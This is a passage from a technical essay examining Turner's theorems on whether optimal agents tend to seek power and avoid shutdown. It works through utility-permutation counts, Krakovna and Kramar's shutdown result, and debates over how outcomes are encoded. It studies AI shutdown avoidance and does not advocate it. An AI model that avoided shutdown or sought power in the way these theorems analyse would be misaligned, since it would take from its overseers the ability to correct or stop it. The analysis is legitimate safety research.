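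In the lamp example, the final states red, blue and dark have utilities 10, 5 and 0. If goals ignore the buttons, four of the six permuted variants favour staying on. If the outcomes are instead the eight action-observation histories, two end in red, two in blue and four in darkness, so their utilities are 10, 10, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Permuting these freely gives 420 different utility functions. Of these, 90 favour staying on, 90 favour switching off, and 240 favour neither because each side has one of the 10s. The two counts differ because they use different sets of variants of the same original goal.

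Turner's defence is reasonable, but it has the cost that Thorstad pointed out with Dreamland: the number of states no longer settles the matter.

### When goals are partly about actions

Tarsney is more willing to think that agents would tend to seek power even when their goals concern their own actions. He leaves the question open, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Some agents would then refuse power however much they lost by doing so, but agents might still be more likely than not to choose it.

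This fits the lamp agent if we add its preference about buttons to a preference about the lamp. Again let the six variants assign 10, 5 and 0 to red, blue and dark. Then add a liking or a dislike for staying on, equally likely and equally strong. If that strength is below 10 (and not exactly 5, which produces ties), staying on still wins in 2/3 of cases. Above 10, the preference about buttons always determines the choice, so the share falls to 1/2 and the majority disappears. Turner's free shuffle resembles this second case because it assigns utilities to complete records regardless of whether they end with the same lamp.

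### Any behaviour can be optimal for something

Turner and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed an even larger class of goals, utility functions over entire histories of the universe, on Ngo's page of short posts. At the time, Turner's theorems covered only finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Ngo doubted that "most" utility functions over histories lead to convergent goals. Suppose an agent chooses many of its actions at random. A short program can produce this agent, but describing it as a utility maximiser requires an extremely complex utility function, because its next random action will contradict any simple one. Many complex utility functions therefore belong to simple agents that pursue nothing in particular.

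Turner shared the intuition for utility functions drawn uniformly over universe histories. These have so many degrees of freedom that any policy maximises expected utility for some such function. In a deterministic world, that function can give utility 1 to the history the policy produces and 0 to every other. He held that reward functions are different because they have more structure. Rewards usually add up over time and depend on what the agent observes from its own position, so the same ways of earning them work repeatedly.

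Another participant noticed that a utility function becomes simple again if it can refer to labels such as "this action was random". It could also count sins, which would make an agent that merely obeys rules look like a utility maximiser. He recommended ruling out such labels because the behaviour in question is choosing actions for the desirability of their expected consequences. With that restriction, one can argue for convergence again, but only among agents that care about consequences. Ngo suspected that training might not produce such agents. He suggested that neural networks may easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan for consequences. In that case, training on nearly any reward function would produce agents without convergent goals.

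### A refutation, or unrealistic goals?

The disappearance counts as a refutation only if every assignment of utilities to action-observation histories is an equally serious candidate goal. Even then, it refutes only the bold version of the thesis, that most goals of any kind favour survival. Most goals about consequences could still favour survival.

The alternative is to argue that nobody builds agents whose goals treat every record of button presses separately. The chatbot's owner, who wants sales, probably doesn't intend such a goal. But this argument assumes that the goals agents acquire resemble the goals people intend. It also starts from a claim about what those goals disregard, rather than from ignorance about them. A preference for simple goals doesn't obviously support that claim. As Turner noted, "reward 1 if the log begins with these actions" is a short description, and it works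 for any actions. ofer replied that few of the goals that depend on the log are this simple, and that the log is only a tiny part of the world.

Suppose a fraction w of the lamp agent's possible goals value only the final lamp, while the rest value button records with no bias towards either first button. Then staying on is optimal for (2/3)w + (1/2)(1 − w), or 1/2 + w/6, of the goals. The 2/3 and the 1/2 follow from the tree, but finding w requires knowing how agents get their goals.

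Utility functions over observation histories are open to the same charge of unrealism as those over action-observation histories. A goal that assigns unrelated utilities to 10¹⁹⁶ webcam recordings is hardly more plausible than one that assigns them to lists of button presses. Turner suggested that a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a random reward function over states. But anyone who dismisses action-observation histories because no real agent has such goals should also discount that danger, and rely instead on the smaller majorities that come from states or a few of their features.

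## What happens when other permutations are used?

In the counts over states, screens and histories, any utility could move to any outcome. Someone might want to allow fewer permutations, for instance because some of them turn a sensible goal into one that nobody would give a machine. The definitions also work with a smaller group of permutations, whose orbits contain only the variants that it produces. The counting proof still holds because it only requires that each permutation sends different settings to different settings and that the results stay in the orbit.

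### Pac-Man with fewer rearrangements

Take the outcomes ghost, cherry and apple again, with three different utilities and an agent that picks the outcome with the most utility. The group determines how the six variants divide into orbits. (Neither of Turner's papers contains this table or the rule behind it.)

| Permutations allowed | Variants favouring survival and death in each orbit | Guaranteed factor for survival |
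|---|---|---|
| None except leaving everything in place | 1 and 0 in four orbits, 0 and 1 in two | none |
| Swapping cherry and apple | 2 and 0 in two orbits, 0 and 2 in one | none |
| Swapping ghost and cherry | 1 and 1 in two orbits, 2 and 0 in one | 1 |
| The three rotations | 2 and 1 in both orbits | 2 |
| All six | 4 and 2 in the only orbit | 2 |

In the first two rows, no permutation moves the highest utility away from the ghost, so every variant of a goal that favours dying also favours dying. The rotations do as well as the full group, because rotating the utilities by one place or by two redirects the agent from the ghost to a different fruit each time, which makes the agent multiply retargetable with factor 2. The shortcut through copies cannot show this, because it requires swaps and no rotation of three outcomes is a swap.

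To find the general rule, put two outcomes in the same class if some permutation in the group moves one to the other. If outcome x has the most utility before a permutation, the outcome that x moves to has the most afterwards. The number of permutations that move x to y is the same for every y in the class of x. Each outcome in that class therefore comes out on top equally often in the orbit, and no outcome outside it ever does. So B beats A with factor n exactly when

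|B ∩ X| ≥ n · |A ∩ X| for every class X.

B must outnumber A by a factor of n within every set of outcomes that the group can exchange. The ghost–cherry swap gives the classes {ghost, cherry} and {apple}. A and B have one outcome each in the first class, so the factor is 1, and the apple doesn't raise it because it is in a separate class.

Allowing fewer permutations can eliminate a large majority. In Turner's example, which has 2 death outcomes and 51 survival outcomes, the full group of permutations gives a factor of 25.5. A group that can exchange the two death outcomes with only two of the survival outcomes gives a factor of 1, even if it permutes the other 49 freely.

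The rule also gives fractional factors, which Theorem 3.6 does not. With two outcomes in A, three in B and all permutations allowed, the factor is 3/2. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that fractional factors hold much more generally, including for lotteries, but they have no proof.

The choice of permutation group makes no difference for agents that behave the same under every parameter setting. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives with probability 2/3 under every setting, so the verdict is survival even for the group in the first row. For an agent that always goes to the ghost, the verdict is death under every group.

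### Why a smaller group cannot reverse the verdict

Under the two weakest groups in the table, the verdict for survival no longer holds, but there is no verdict for death either. The reason applies to any subgroup H of a group G, meaning a group whose permutations all belong to G. Every orbit of G divides into whole orbits of H. If at least as many settings favoured A as B in each orbit of H, adding the counts would give the same result in every orbit of G. So if more settings favour B than A in even one orbit of G, no subgroup of G can give a verdict for A. A subgroup can still have individual orbits in which more settings favour A, as in the first two rows.

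By the same addition, a factor guaranteed for H is also guaranteed for G. A theorem about a smaller group is therefore harder to prove and more informative. Among groups that permute the listed outcomes, S_d gives the weakest theorem.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a result for a smaller group. They start from the objection that training shapes an agent's goals, so most rearranged goals may be irrelevant. They consider only the training-compatible goals, which are the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level during training. Rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level are both compatible with that training. In a test with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

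Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state that it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further unseen states. They permute rewards only among unseen states, so the rewards of training states stay fixed. If shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal and the agent cares enough about later rewards, shutdown must have a higher reward than any unseen state that the agent can reach and then revisit indefinitely. Otherwise the repeated visits would be worth more. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of these revisitable states gives that state the higher reward, so shutdown is no longer optimal. With n such states there are n swaps, and they never give the same result, because each makes a different state the best of the group. So avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals in each orbit.

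How many states qualify depends on the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the state qualifies when γ^(k−1)/(1−γ) is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9 this covers states up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99 up to 459. (The formula follows from Krakovna and Kramar's definition, but the numbers are not theirs.)

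This restriction leaves the factor intact because shutdown is among the unseen states. If the agent had experienced shutdown in training, the permutations would have to leave its reward in place. Shutdown then couldn't be swapped with any other state, just as the ghost stays fixed under the cherry–apple swap. The agent might still avoid shutdown, but the theorem would give no reason to expect it.

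The proof also needs an assumption that Krakovna and Kramar don't list. They say that permuting the rewards of unseen states always turns a compatible goal into another compatible goal, but this can fail if the agent can reach an unseen state from a training state. Suppose that in a training state the agent takes a path with a reward of 5 and never tries an action that leads to an unseen state with a reward of 0. If a permutation moves a reward of 10 to that unseen state, the agent's behaviour in training is no longer optimal. One can rule this out by assuming that the agent cannot get from training states to unseen ones, but they assume only the converse, that it cannot get from the new state back to training states. CoinRun may satisfy the extra condition, since nothing the agent does in one level moves the coin in another.

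### Two groups acting on the same settings

Two groups can each contain permutations that the other lacks. Each row of the Pac-Man table has a total of 4 variants that favour survival and 2 that favour death, because every group divides the same six settings into orbits.

When Θ, the set of allowed settings, is finite, two groups of permutations cannot lead to opposite verdicts about A and B. A group strictly favours B if at least as many settings favour B as A in every orbit, and more settings favour B than A in at least one orbit. Each setting in Θ belongs to exactly one of the group's orbits, so adding up the orbits shows that more settings favour B than A in Θ as a whole. If a second group strictly favoured A, the same argument would show that more settings in Θ favour A than B, which is a contradiction.

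Neither the argument nor the published definitions require the groups to permute outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli require only that S_d act on a set that contains Θ, which means that each permutation moves settings around and that performing two permutations in turn has the same effect as performing their combination. Their rule with a numerical parameter relies on this freedom. Under that rule, only the number 1 out of six leads to the ghost. A group that shuffles 1, 2 and 3 among themselves, and 4, 5 and 6 among themselves, reduces the factor from 5 to 2. If no permutation moves the 1, there is no guarantee. No group acting on these six numbers can make the result favour the ghost. That would take a different Θ, for example one with ten extra numbers that all lead to the ghost, which would make the count 11 to 5 in its favour.

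When Θ is infinite, the same set of settings can support opposite conclusions. For example, Θ could contain the six Pac-Man utility functions built from 10, 5 and 0, along with every version obtained by repeatedly doubling all the utilities. These functions can be grouped into triples, each with one function that favours survival and two that favour the ghost. The numbers below are the utilities of ghost, cherry and apple, in that order.

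| Triple | Favours survival | Favours the ghost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 10, 0) | (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 10, 5) | (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10) |
| 3 | (5, 0, 10) | (40, 20, 0) and (40, 0, 20) |
| 4 | (0, 5, 10) | (80, 40, 0) and (80, 0, 40) |
| 5 | (10, 20, 0) | (160, 80, 0) and (160, 0, 80) |

The triples use up the ghost functions four times as fast as the survival functions, counted in doublings, but neither kind runs out, and every utility function in the family appears in exactly one triple. Let S_3 act by permuting the three members of each triple. Every orbit then has two utility functions that favour the ghost and one that favours survival. The agent is therefore multiply retargetable from survival to death with factor 2, and by Theorem 3.6 death is favoured. If the same S_3 instead permutes the utilities of ghost, cherry and apple, with the outcomes, the agent and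 the set of utility functions unchanged, survival is favoured by 2 to 1.

The published definitions allow these triples, although nobody would seriously propose them as a way of varying a goal. The fifth, for example, turns an agent that likes cherries into one that likes the ghost and has eight times as much at stake. Requiring every permutation to move utilities between the listed outcomes would exclude these triples and would also prevent any reversal over an infinite Θ. Any two groups of such permutations are subgroups of S_d, whose orbits are finite, so the addition argument works inside each orbit of S_d.

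### Turning the count into a probability

If a distribution gives every member of an orbit the same weight, the count can be read as a probability. For a general group, the corresponding condition is that applying any of its permutations to every setting in a set produces a set with the same probability. The following lemma, which is in neither of Turner's papers, then holds for any finite group whose permutations keep every setting inside Θ.

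*If B beats A with factor n in every orbit, then under every distribution that the group leaves unchanged, the agent is at least n times as likely to have a setting that favours B as one that favours A.*

To prove this, we draw a setting θ from the distribution and then pick a permutation φ uniformly at random from the group. Since the group leaves the distribution unchanged, φ·θ has the same distribution as θ. Once θ is fixed, φ·θ is equally likely to be any member of θ's orbit, so it favours B with probability N_B divided by the size of the orbit, and A with probability N_A divided by the same size. The first probability is at least n times the second in every orbit, so the same is true of their averages over θ.

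For example, Turner and colleagues consider drawing each state's reward independently from a single distribution, which may have any shape. Permuting the states doesn't change the joint distribution of rewards, so a guarantee proved with any group of state permutations applies to it.

The lemma also helps when the parameter is a distribution over utility functions, a case that Turner and Tadepalli include. If no permutation changes the distribution, its orbit has only one member. Under the definition of "most", the theorem then shows only that B is at least as probable as A under that distribution, whatever n is. Applying the lemma to individual utility functions restores the factor of n.

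Other distributions are unchanged only under a small group of permutations. Suppose the agent likes or dislikes fruit in general, so that the utilities of cherry and apple are nearly equal, and the ghost's utility is drawn independently from the same distribution as the agent's liking for fruit. Swapping cherry and apple leaves the whole distribution unchanged, but swapping ghost and cherry does not. The probability of survival is then close to 1/2 instead of 2/3, because having a second fruit available rarely changes whether the agent prefers to survive. If the ghost's utility came from a distribution with much higher values, death could be almost certain, even though the distribution would still be unchanged under the cherry–apple swap. This agrees with the table, which gives no guarantee for that swap.

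Krakovna and Kramar turn a count into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly from the compatible set. Doubling all rewards never changes which behaviour is optimal, so this set is unbounded and, strictly speaking, a uniform draw requires a limit on the size of rewards. If the same limit applies to every unseen state and the condition about training states holds, permuting the unseen states does not change the distribution of the draw. The lemma then implies that, with probability at least n/(n+1), the agent's goal makes avoiding shutdown optimal.

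Two finite groups of permutations cannot lead to strictly opposite conclusions about a distribution that both leave unchanged. Suppose one group implies that the agent is at least n times as likely to prefer B as to prefer A, where n is greater than 1, and the other implies that the agent is at least as likely to prefer A as to prefer B. Both can be true only if both probabilities are zero, which means the agent almost never has a preference between A and B.

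No distribution over the doubled utility functions is unchanged under both the triples and the relabelling of outcomes. Relabelling requires the six functions at each scale to be equally probable, and the triples connect each scale to larger ones. Together they would make infinitely many functions equally probable, and the probabilities could not add up to 1. Some distributions are unchanged under just one of the two groups. For example, if the first triple has probability 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, each divided equally among its three members, then the probability that the agent's goal favours the ghost is 2/3. But someone who adopts that distribution already believes that the agent is twice as likely to have such a goal as not.

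### Permutations that keep outcomes together

Someone who lists four ghost screens separately may still think they belong together, and may allow only permutations that keep them together. A permutation is one-to-one, so it can't move the four screens to the two fruits. The permitted permutations therefore shuffle the screens among themselves and either swap the fruits or leave them alone. There are 24 × 2 = 48 of them, and they form the group S_4 × S_2.

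This group permutes the four screens among themselves and the two fruits among themselves. All 48 variants favour death if a screen has the highest utility, and all 48 favour survival if a fruit does, so there is no longer a general tendency towards either survival or death.

Splitting every outcome in two restores it. There are again six outcomes, now in three pairs, and a permutation can swap one pair with another. The permutations that keep every pair together also number 48 (6 × 2³), but these can map any outcome to any other.

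| Outcomes listed | Permutations allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ghost, cherry, apple | all 6 | survival, factor 2 |
| four ghost screens, cherry, apple | all 720 | death, factor 2 |
| four ghost screens, cherry, apple | the 48 that keep the screens together | none |
| two versions of each outcome | all 720 | survival, factor 2 |
| two versions of each outcome | the 48 that keep the pairs together | survival, factor 2 |

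Permutations that preserve a grouping can exchange only groups of equal size. If the ghost and the cherry each have four versions and the apple has one, ghost versions can swap with cherry versions but not with the apple, so survival has a factor of 1. The outcome partition and the permutation group therefore cannot be chosen independently. Listing the outcomes more finely on one side and then allowing only permutations that keep the original outcomes together doesn't restore the original count.

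Restricting the goals doesn't restore the count of 4 to 2 either. Suppose Θ contains only utility functions that value all four ghost screens equally, such as one that assigns 10 to each screen, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. Exchanging the ghost with the cherry should give 5 to each screen and 10 to the cherry, but no permutation of the six values can do this, because they include four 10s and only one 5. Even with all 720 permutations, the orbit inside Θ has two members, which differ only in the values of the fruits, and both favour the ghost. To recover the count, S_3 has to permute the three values for ghost, cherry and apple, with each screen taking the ghost's value. The published definitions permit this, but in effect it lists the ghost as a single outcome again.

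### Keys, swords, torches and amulets

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli use S_4 to permute the four item weights, which are shared values of this kind. The guaranteed factor for leaving the first room is then 3, much smaller than the factor guaranteed when the permutations shuffle whole screens.

The smaller factor does not come from using a subgroup of the screen permutations, so the result about subgroups does not show how the two factors compare. Suppose, as an invented example, that three screens show only a key and five show only a sword, and that keys have a weight of 2 and swords a weight of 5. Three screens then have a reward of 2 and five have a reward of 5. Swapping the weights gives three rewards of 5 and five of 2, which no permutation of the screens can produce.

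The factor of 3 is also only a lower bound, and for many weights the choice of permutations doesn't matter. Turner and Tadepalli note that a player who explores three more rooms can end with both a key and a sword. If all the weights are positive, having both is always worth more than having only a key, so a perfect maximiser would leave the first room whichever permutations were allowed. Turner and Tadepalli do not draw this conclusion. They state the factor of 3 for all real weights, although the last steps of their proof cover only positive ones.

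The permutations matter when some weights are negative. If the weights are 5, −1, −2 and −3, the player wants only the item worth 5. Of the 24 variants, only the six in which that item is the key can favour staying. The other 18 favour leaving, so the factor is at least 3.

All this assumes an agent that can find the items. According to Turner and Tadepalli, DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never reaches the first key, so changing the item weights doesn't affect what it learns. It stays in the first room under every setting, whichever group of permutations is used. They expect algorithms that explore better, such as Go-Explore, to be more retargetable.

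Even for a capable learner, a single setting of the weights may prevent the theorem from applying. If all four weights are zero, the agent gets no reward signal, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to stay in the first room because of inductive bias, the tendencies that a learning algorithm has before any reward shapes its behaviour. Every permutation of four zeros gives four zeros, so this setting's orbit has only one member, even under a larger group of permutations. That member favours staying, so the definition of "most" is not met even with factor 1, whatever happens in the other orbits. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude this setting from their analysis of reinforcement learning.

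Excluding a single point matters little if the weights come from a continuous distribution, because the point has probability zero. Very small weights could be a bigger problem. If the rewards were so weak that training barely changed the agent, all 24 variants of a setting might leave it in the first room, and a whole region of such settings can have positive probability.

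## Does the agent's own encoding settle what the outcomes are?

All the counts so far started from a list of outcomes that somebody had chosen. Turner argues that the agent's design already contains this list, so nobody outside the machine gets to choose it. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he responds to several people who had told him that his theorems need subjective modelling decisions, a view he says he used to share.

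### From the encoding to the count

His argument has three steps.

1. The designer decides in what form the agent receives states and issues actions. The states might be camera images or Pac-Man screens, and the actions might be numbers from 1 to 10 that go to a robot's motors.
2. These encodings and the world's dynamics together fix what the agent sees after each action. If that depends only on what it sees now and on its latest action, they define a Markov decision process without rewards.
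3. The theorems apply to that process, so what most optimal policies do in it is a matter of fact. We may not know how a particular machine encodes its states, but we can't fill the gap with whatever we like.

Turner applies this to a critic who says that the ghost in Pac-Man is secretly "5 googolplex" different final states. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) He replies that this claim about the encoding is "both falsifiable and false". It implies that someone could write reward functions that distinguish 5 googolplex versions of the same game-over state. He concedes that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, because death would lead to so many different final states.

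Turner's reply looks easier than it is because 5 googolplex is such a large number of states. An input that distinguished that many would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a critic needs far fewer states. If the game-over screen shows which dots the player has left uneaten, ten dots alone allow up to 1,024 versions of that screen, and under his own argument Turner has to count every one that the player can reach. The number of screens on which the player is alive grows too, so most outcomes may still be ones where the player survives, but one has to look at the code to find out.

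The AI researcher Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, worried that testing a claim about the encoding would mean running optimal policies to see whether they seek power, which could be catastrophic. Turner answered that the dynamics and the two encodings determine the decision process, so one can test the claim by inspecting them, without running any policies. He also found the reverse inference interesting, since an agent's observed tendency to seek power would be some evidence about its encoding.

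### Who chooses the interface?

Shimi agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. He said that the world does constrain the decision process once the interface between agent and world is fixed, but that the choice of interface is then where the subjectivity lies. His example was a Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. It has one way to die and one way to live, so survival doesn't account for most of the outcomes.

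Shimi suggested that designers' goals narrow the choice of encoding. Designers want a simple model, which favours fewer states and actions, but they also want a competent agent, which favours more. His three-state Pac-Man is too simple for a competent agent, and ofer's state with a blog that nobody reads is more complex than designers would want. Shimi doubted that one encoding balances these goals perfectly, but he expected the acceptable ones to be similar enough that the differences probably wouldn't change the conclusion about power-seeking.

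The problem with this suggestion is that competence depends on the task. An agent that only has to collect cherries doesn't need to encode where the apples are. A designer can safely merge two states if they have the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so which states can be merged depends on the reward function. If the agent has to do well under every reassignment of rewards to states, no two states have the same reward under all of them, so none can be merged. Shimi's balance therefore exists only relative to a family of goals, but the list of states was supposed to determine that family. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) similarly states that a model recovering the full state from observations can serve many tasks, as long as those tasks are defined within the given state space.

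Simplicity can also lead to a finer encoding. The easiest interface to give a robot is often the raw output of its camera, which has far more possible values than any list of states an engineer would write by hand.

Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique, because he wants to predict what will happen with the agents we build. His procedure has four steps:

1. Consider the underlying environment, which he assumes to be Markovian.
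2. Consider the different encodings that we might supply to the agent.
3. For each encoding, fix a distribution over reward functions that reflects the goals we expect to assign.
4. See what the theory predicts.

He says the prediction has no subjective degrees of freedom left once we have accounted for the dynamics, our beliefs about the architecture, and our beliefs about the rewards under each architecture.

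If P(e) is the probability that designers use encoding e, and s(e) is the probability of survival under it, the predicted probability of survival is the sum of P(e)·s(e) over all encodings. (This notation is not Turner's.) Suppose the designers of Pac-Man use the three-outcome list with probability 0.8, the list with four ghost screens with probability 0.1, and a list with one ghost and one fruit with probability 0.1. If all permutations of the utilities are equally likely, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2, or about 62 per cent.

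This is a sensible way to make a forecast, but it gives up an advantage of the original theorems, which didn't require agreement on which goals are likely. Someone who knows the distribution over reward functions in Turner's third step can calculate directly how often survival is optimal, without counting permutations.

Turner finds it plausible that the choice of encoding will not affect the prediction very much in practice, but says he is not yet claiming this. The evidence from *Montezuma's Revenge* is mixed. Moving from screens to items only shrinks the guaranteed factor, but moving from actions to later states can reverse the conclusion. Turner told ofer that encodings determine which reward functions we can express and that the theory ought to reflect this, so he wouldn't regard the sensitivity as a defect.

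### A table, a camera and a diamond

His argument works best for a simple game player that stores its estimates in a table with one row per state. If the rows are ghost, cherry and apple, a reward function is a list of three numbers, so it must give the same reward to a death with an odd score and a death with an even score. Another programmer might also record the score and the player's direction, which gives four ghost rows. If the player can choose among them, most permutations now favour death. The two programmers have built different agents, and each count of outcomes is correct for its own agent.

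Even an agent that plays a video game can violate the condition in Turner's second step. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts turn blue and he can eat them for a few seconds. A single screen image doesn't show exactly how much of that time is left, so the next image can depend on earlier ones as well as the current one. Turner thinks the same point holds when the agent sees only part of the state, but he doesn't argue for it. In that case, there is also more than one candidate for the list of outcomes. The programmer can compute rewards from the game's memory, which may record things that never appear on the screen, so the states that rewards distinguish may differ from the states the agent sees.

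Now take a robot that can switch itself off or settle in one of two rooms, and that receives raw camera images. When it is off, its input is always the same black image. In each room, sensor noise produces one of 100 equally likely images, and no image occurs in both rooms. The robot cares about its average reward over a long stay. It can choose the room but not the noise, so each room is a lottery over 100 images. (This example and its figures come from no published source.)

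Without noise, staying on would be optimal for 2/3 of the permuted reward functions. With noise, suppose we draw each image's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average reward in each room is then close to 1/2, so the decision depends mostly on whether the black image's reward is above or below 1/2. Staying on is optimal in only about 52 per cent of cases.

For some other rewards, most permuted variants favour switching off. If 181 of the 201 images have reward 1 and the other 20 have reward 0, the black image has reward 1 in 181/201 of the variants, or 90 per cent. In nearly all of these, each room contains some images with reward 0, so its average reward is below 1 and the robot does better to switch off. If a switched-off robot's camera were also noisy and produced 100 equally likely dark images, one could swap those images with the images of either room, which would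 restore the factor of 2 in favour of survival.

Whether a dead camera produces noise is a fact about the encoding, so Turner's reply technically covers this robot. But it is hard to believe that a robot's attitude to shutdown depends on camera noise. Most people would say that the robot has three places to be and that the noise is irrelevant. Reinforcement learning theory models this situation as a block Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a great many observations but a small set of hidden states governs the dynamics. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can plan over the hidden states directly if it can learn which one each observation comes from, which requires different hidden states to produce distinguishable observations. Counting hidden states brings the robot's figure back to 2/3. But the designer supplied only images, and the robot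 had to learn how to group them into the three states.

An agent with learned goals about objects is even further from Turner's picture. Suppose training produces an agent that infers a diamond's location from camera images and rates possible futures by what happens to the diamond. Its goal ignores most differences between images, such as the brightness of the room, but can distinguish futures that look identical to the agent. If someone fixes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and sells the diamond, the camera shows the same thing as before. A goal about images assigns this future the same utility as one where the diamond stays in place, but a goal about the diamond doesn't, and an agent that foresees the swap will act differently under the two goals. The input format is the same under both goals, so we can't use it to determine which futures the agent's goal distinguishes.

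The choice of outcomes affects whether a randomly permuted goal tends to favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent can put the diamond in any of ten boxes and then either switch off or stay on and watch the box. If the outcomes are final images, switching off leads to one outcome, a black image, and staying on leads to ten, so a randomly permuted goal favours staying on with probability 10/11. If the outcomes are the diamond's location and whether the agent is on, each option leads to ten outcomes and the probability is 1/2. If only the location matters, the agent is indifferent. Shutdown is a single final state for the agent's camera, but a goal about the world can also depend on what happens after shutdown.

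Rewards may not determine which kind of goal the agent acquires. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a variable as latent for someone who has no immediate access to it when making a decision. Developers cannot give direct feedback about variables that are latent for them, so the training objective cannot depend directly on those variables. If the developers see only the camera images, an agent earns the same reward for guarding the diamond as for keeping it visible in the images. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that a trained agent often doesn't adopt its reward function as its goal, especially when the situation differs from training. He thinks a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

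Turner's argument was not about such agents. In the comments on the post, he explains that by "model" he does not mean a world model inside the agent that it might have goals over. He also sets aside the fact that people usually express rewards through features or abstractions instead of assigning a number to every state.

Within those limits, his reply establishes that the count has one correct answer if the encodings are fixed, the agent observes the whole state, the dynamics are Markovian, and the goals in question are all the permuted reward functions over the encoded states. A critic who thinks the count should be different has to dispute one of these conditions rather than imagine extra versions of the ghost. He doesn't choose between encodings in the reply, or say whether the agent's goals depend on every distinction that the encoding allows.

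### Can a policy reveal the agent's outcomes?

An agent's behaviour might reveal which outcomes its goals distinguish, even if the input format doesn't. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that one can reconstruct a model of the world from what a capable agent does. Their agent accepts instructions, such as "go to the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher", and carries out long sequences of them nearly as well as possible.

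To estimate the probability that an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, Richens and colleagues give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can move "left" first and then succeed at most k times in 100 attempts at the transition, or move "right" first and then succeed more than k times. A competent agent chooses the first move whose required result is likelier. If it switches from right to left when k reaches about 30, the probability is about 0.3. The possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the goal. They tested a simplified version of the method on an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

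The method cannot discover which outcomes the agent recognises, because the experimenter names s and s′ in every question. An experimenter who splits s′ into two states has to ask about each and gets two probabilities instead of one. The experimenter also supplies the agent's goals, so the agent's answers show which differences it can act on when instructed to, but not which would matter to it if it had goals of its own.

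Richens and colleagues say they want to recover the real dynamics of the environment, not the agent's subjective model. They also describe a variant that recovers something like the subjective model, assuming the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model's predictions. This variant still produces a table of probabilities for moving between the states on the experimenter's list. They note that researchers studying the internal activations of neural networks face a similar choice between assuming the state space and trying to find it by unsupervised learning.

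The result in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) depends even more obviously on the list. The paper proves that learning which policy is optimal for a given reward function provides exactly n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits. Splitting each state into four raises this to 12 bits, even if the agent does the same thing in all four versions of a state.

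Both results assume that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the method of Richens and colleagues to agents that don't. His theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. It must know the transition probabilities to choose its first move well, but afterwards it can act at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. So even if two agents have the same camera, what we can recover from each depends on whether its goals are about the world or about the images, and we have to know which before we start.

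We also cannot infer the goal and the model together from behaviour without further assumptions because, as Levine notes, many different pairs of a goal and a model lead to the same behaviour. For example, a player who always avoids the apple may dislike apples or may believe that this one is poisoned.

Even a correct model of the world may not determine what the outcomes are. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), the hidden state is a list of normally distributed numbers, and the observations determine it only up to a rotation. To count outcomes there, someone has to divide the space into regions, and boxes drawn along one set of axes will differ from boxes drawn along the rotated axes.

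*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) comes closest to comparing the concepts of two minds. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different hidden variables, and it gives conditions under which one agent's variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. If a trained agent met these conditions, we could translate some of its concepts into ours. But the translation could merge outcomes, because a function can send many values to one. If the agent's model contains a hundred temperatures and ours contains only hot and cold, a perfect translation from its concepts to ours turns a hundred outcomes into two.

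## Is this the old problem with the principle of indifference?

Writers on probability have known since the nineteenth century that an answer can depend on how one lists the possibilities. The problem arises from the *principle of indifference*, which says that if we know no reason to expect one possibility rather than another, we should give them equal probability. This principle gives each face of an unfamiliar die a probability of 1/6. But if we list only two possibilities, a six and anything else, it gives the six a probability of 1/2. Philosophers call this the partition problem, and a list with four ghost screens and two fruits looks like another case of it.

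The problem is easy to solve for a die, because "anything else" consists of five possibilities, each just like rolling a six. This solution requires a list of possibilities that can't be divided further, and a quantity that varies continuously has no such list.

### A factory and a circle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the standard example, which a blogger repeats in *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. How likely is the next cube to have a side of at most 1 centimetre?

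| Quantity treated as uniform | Full range | Small cubes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Face area | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

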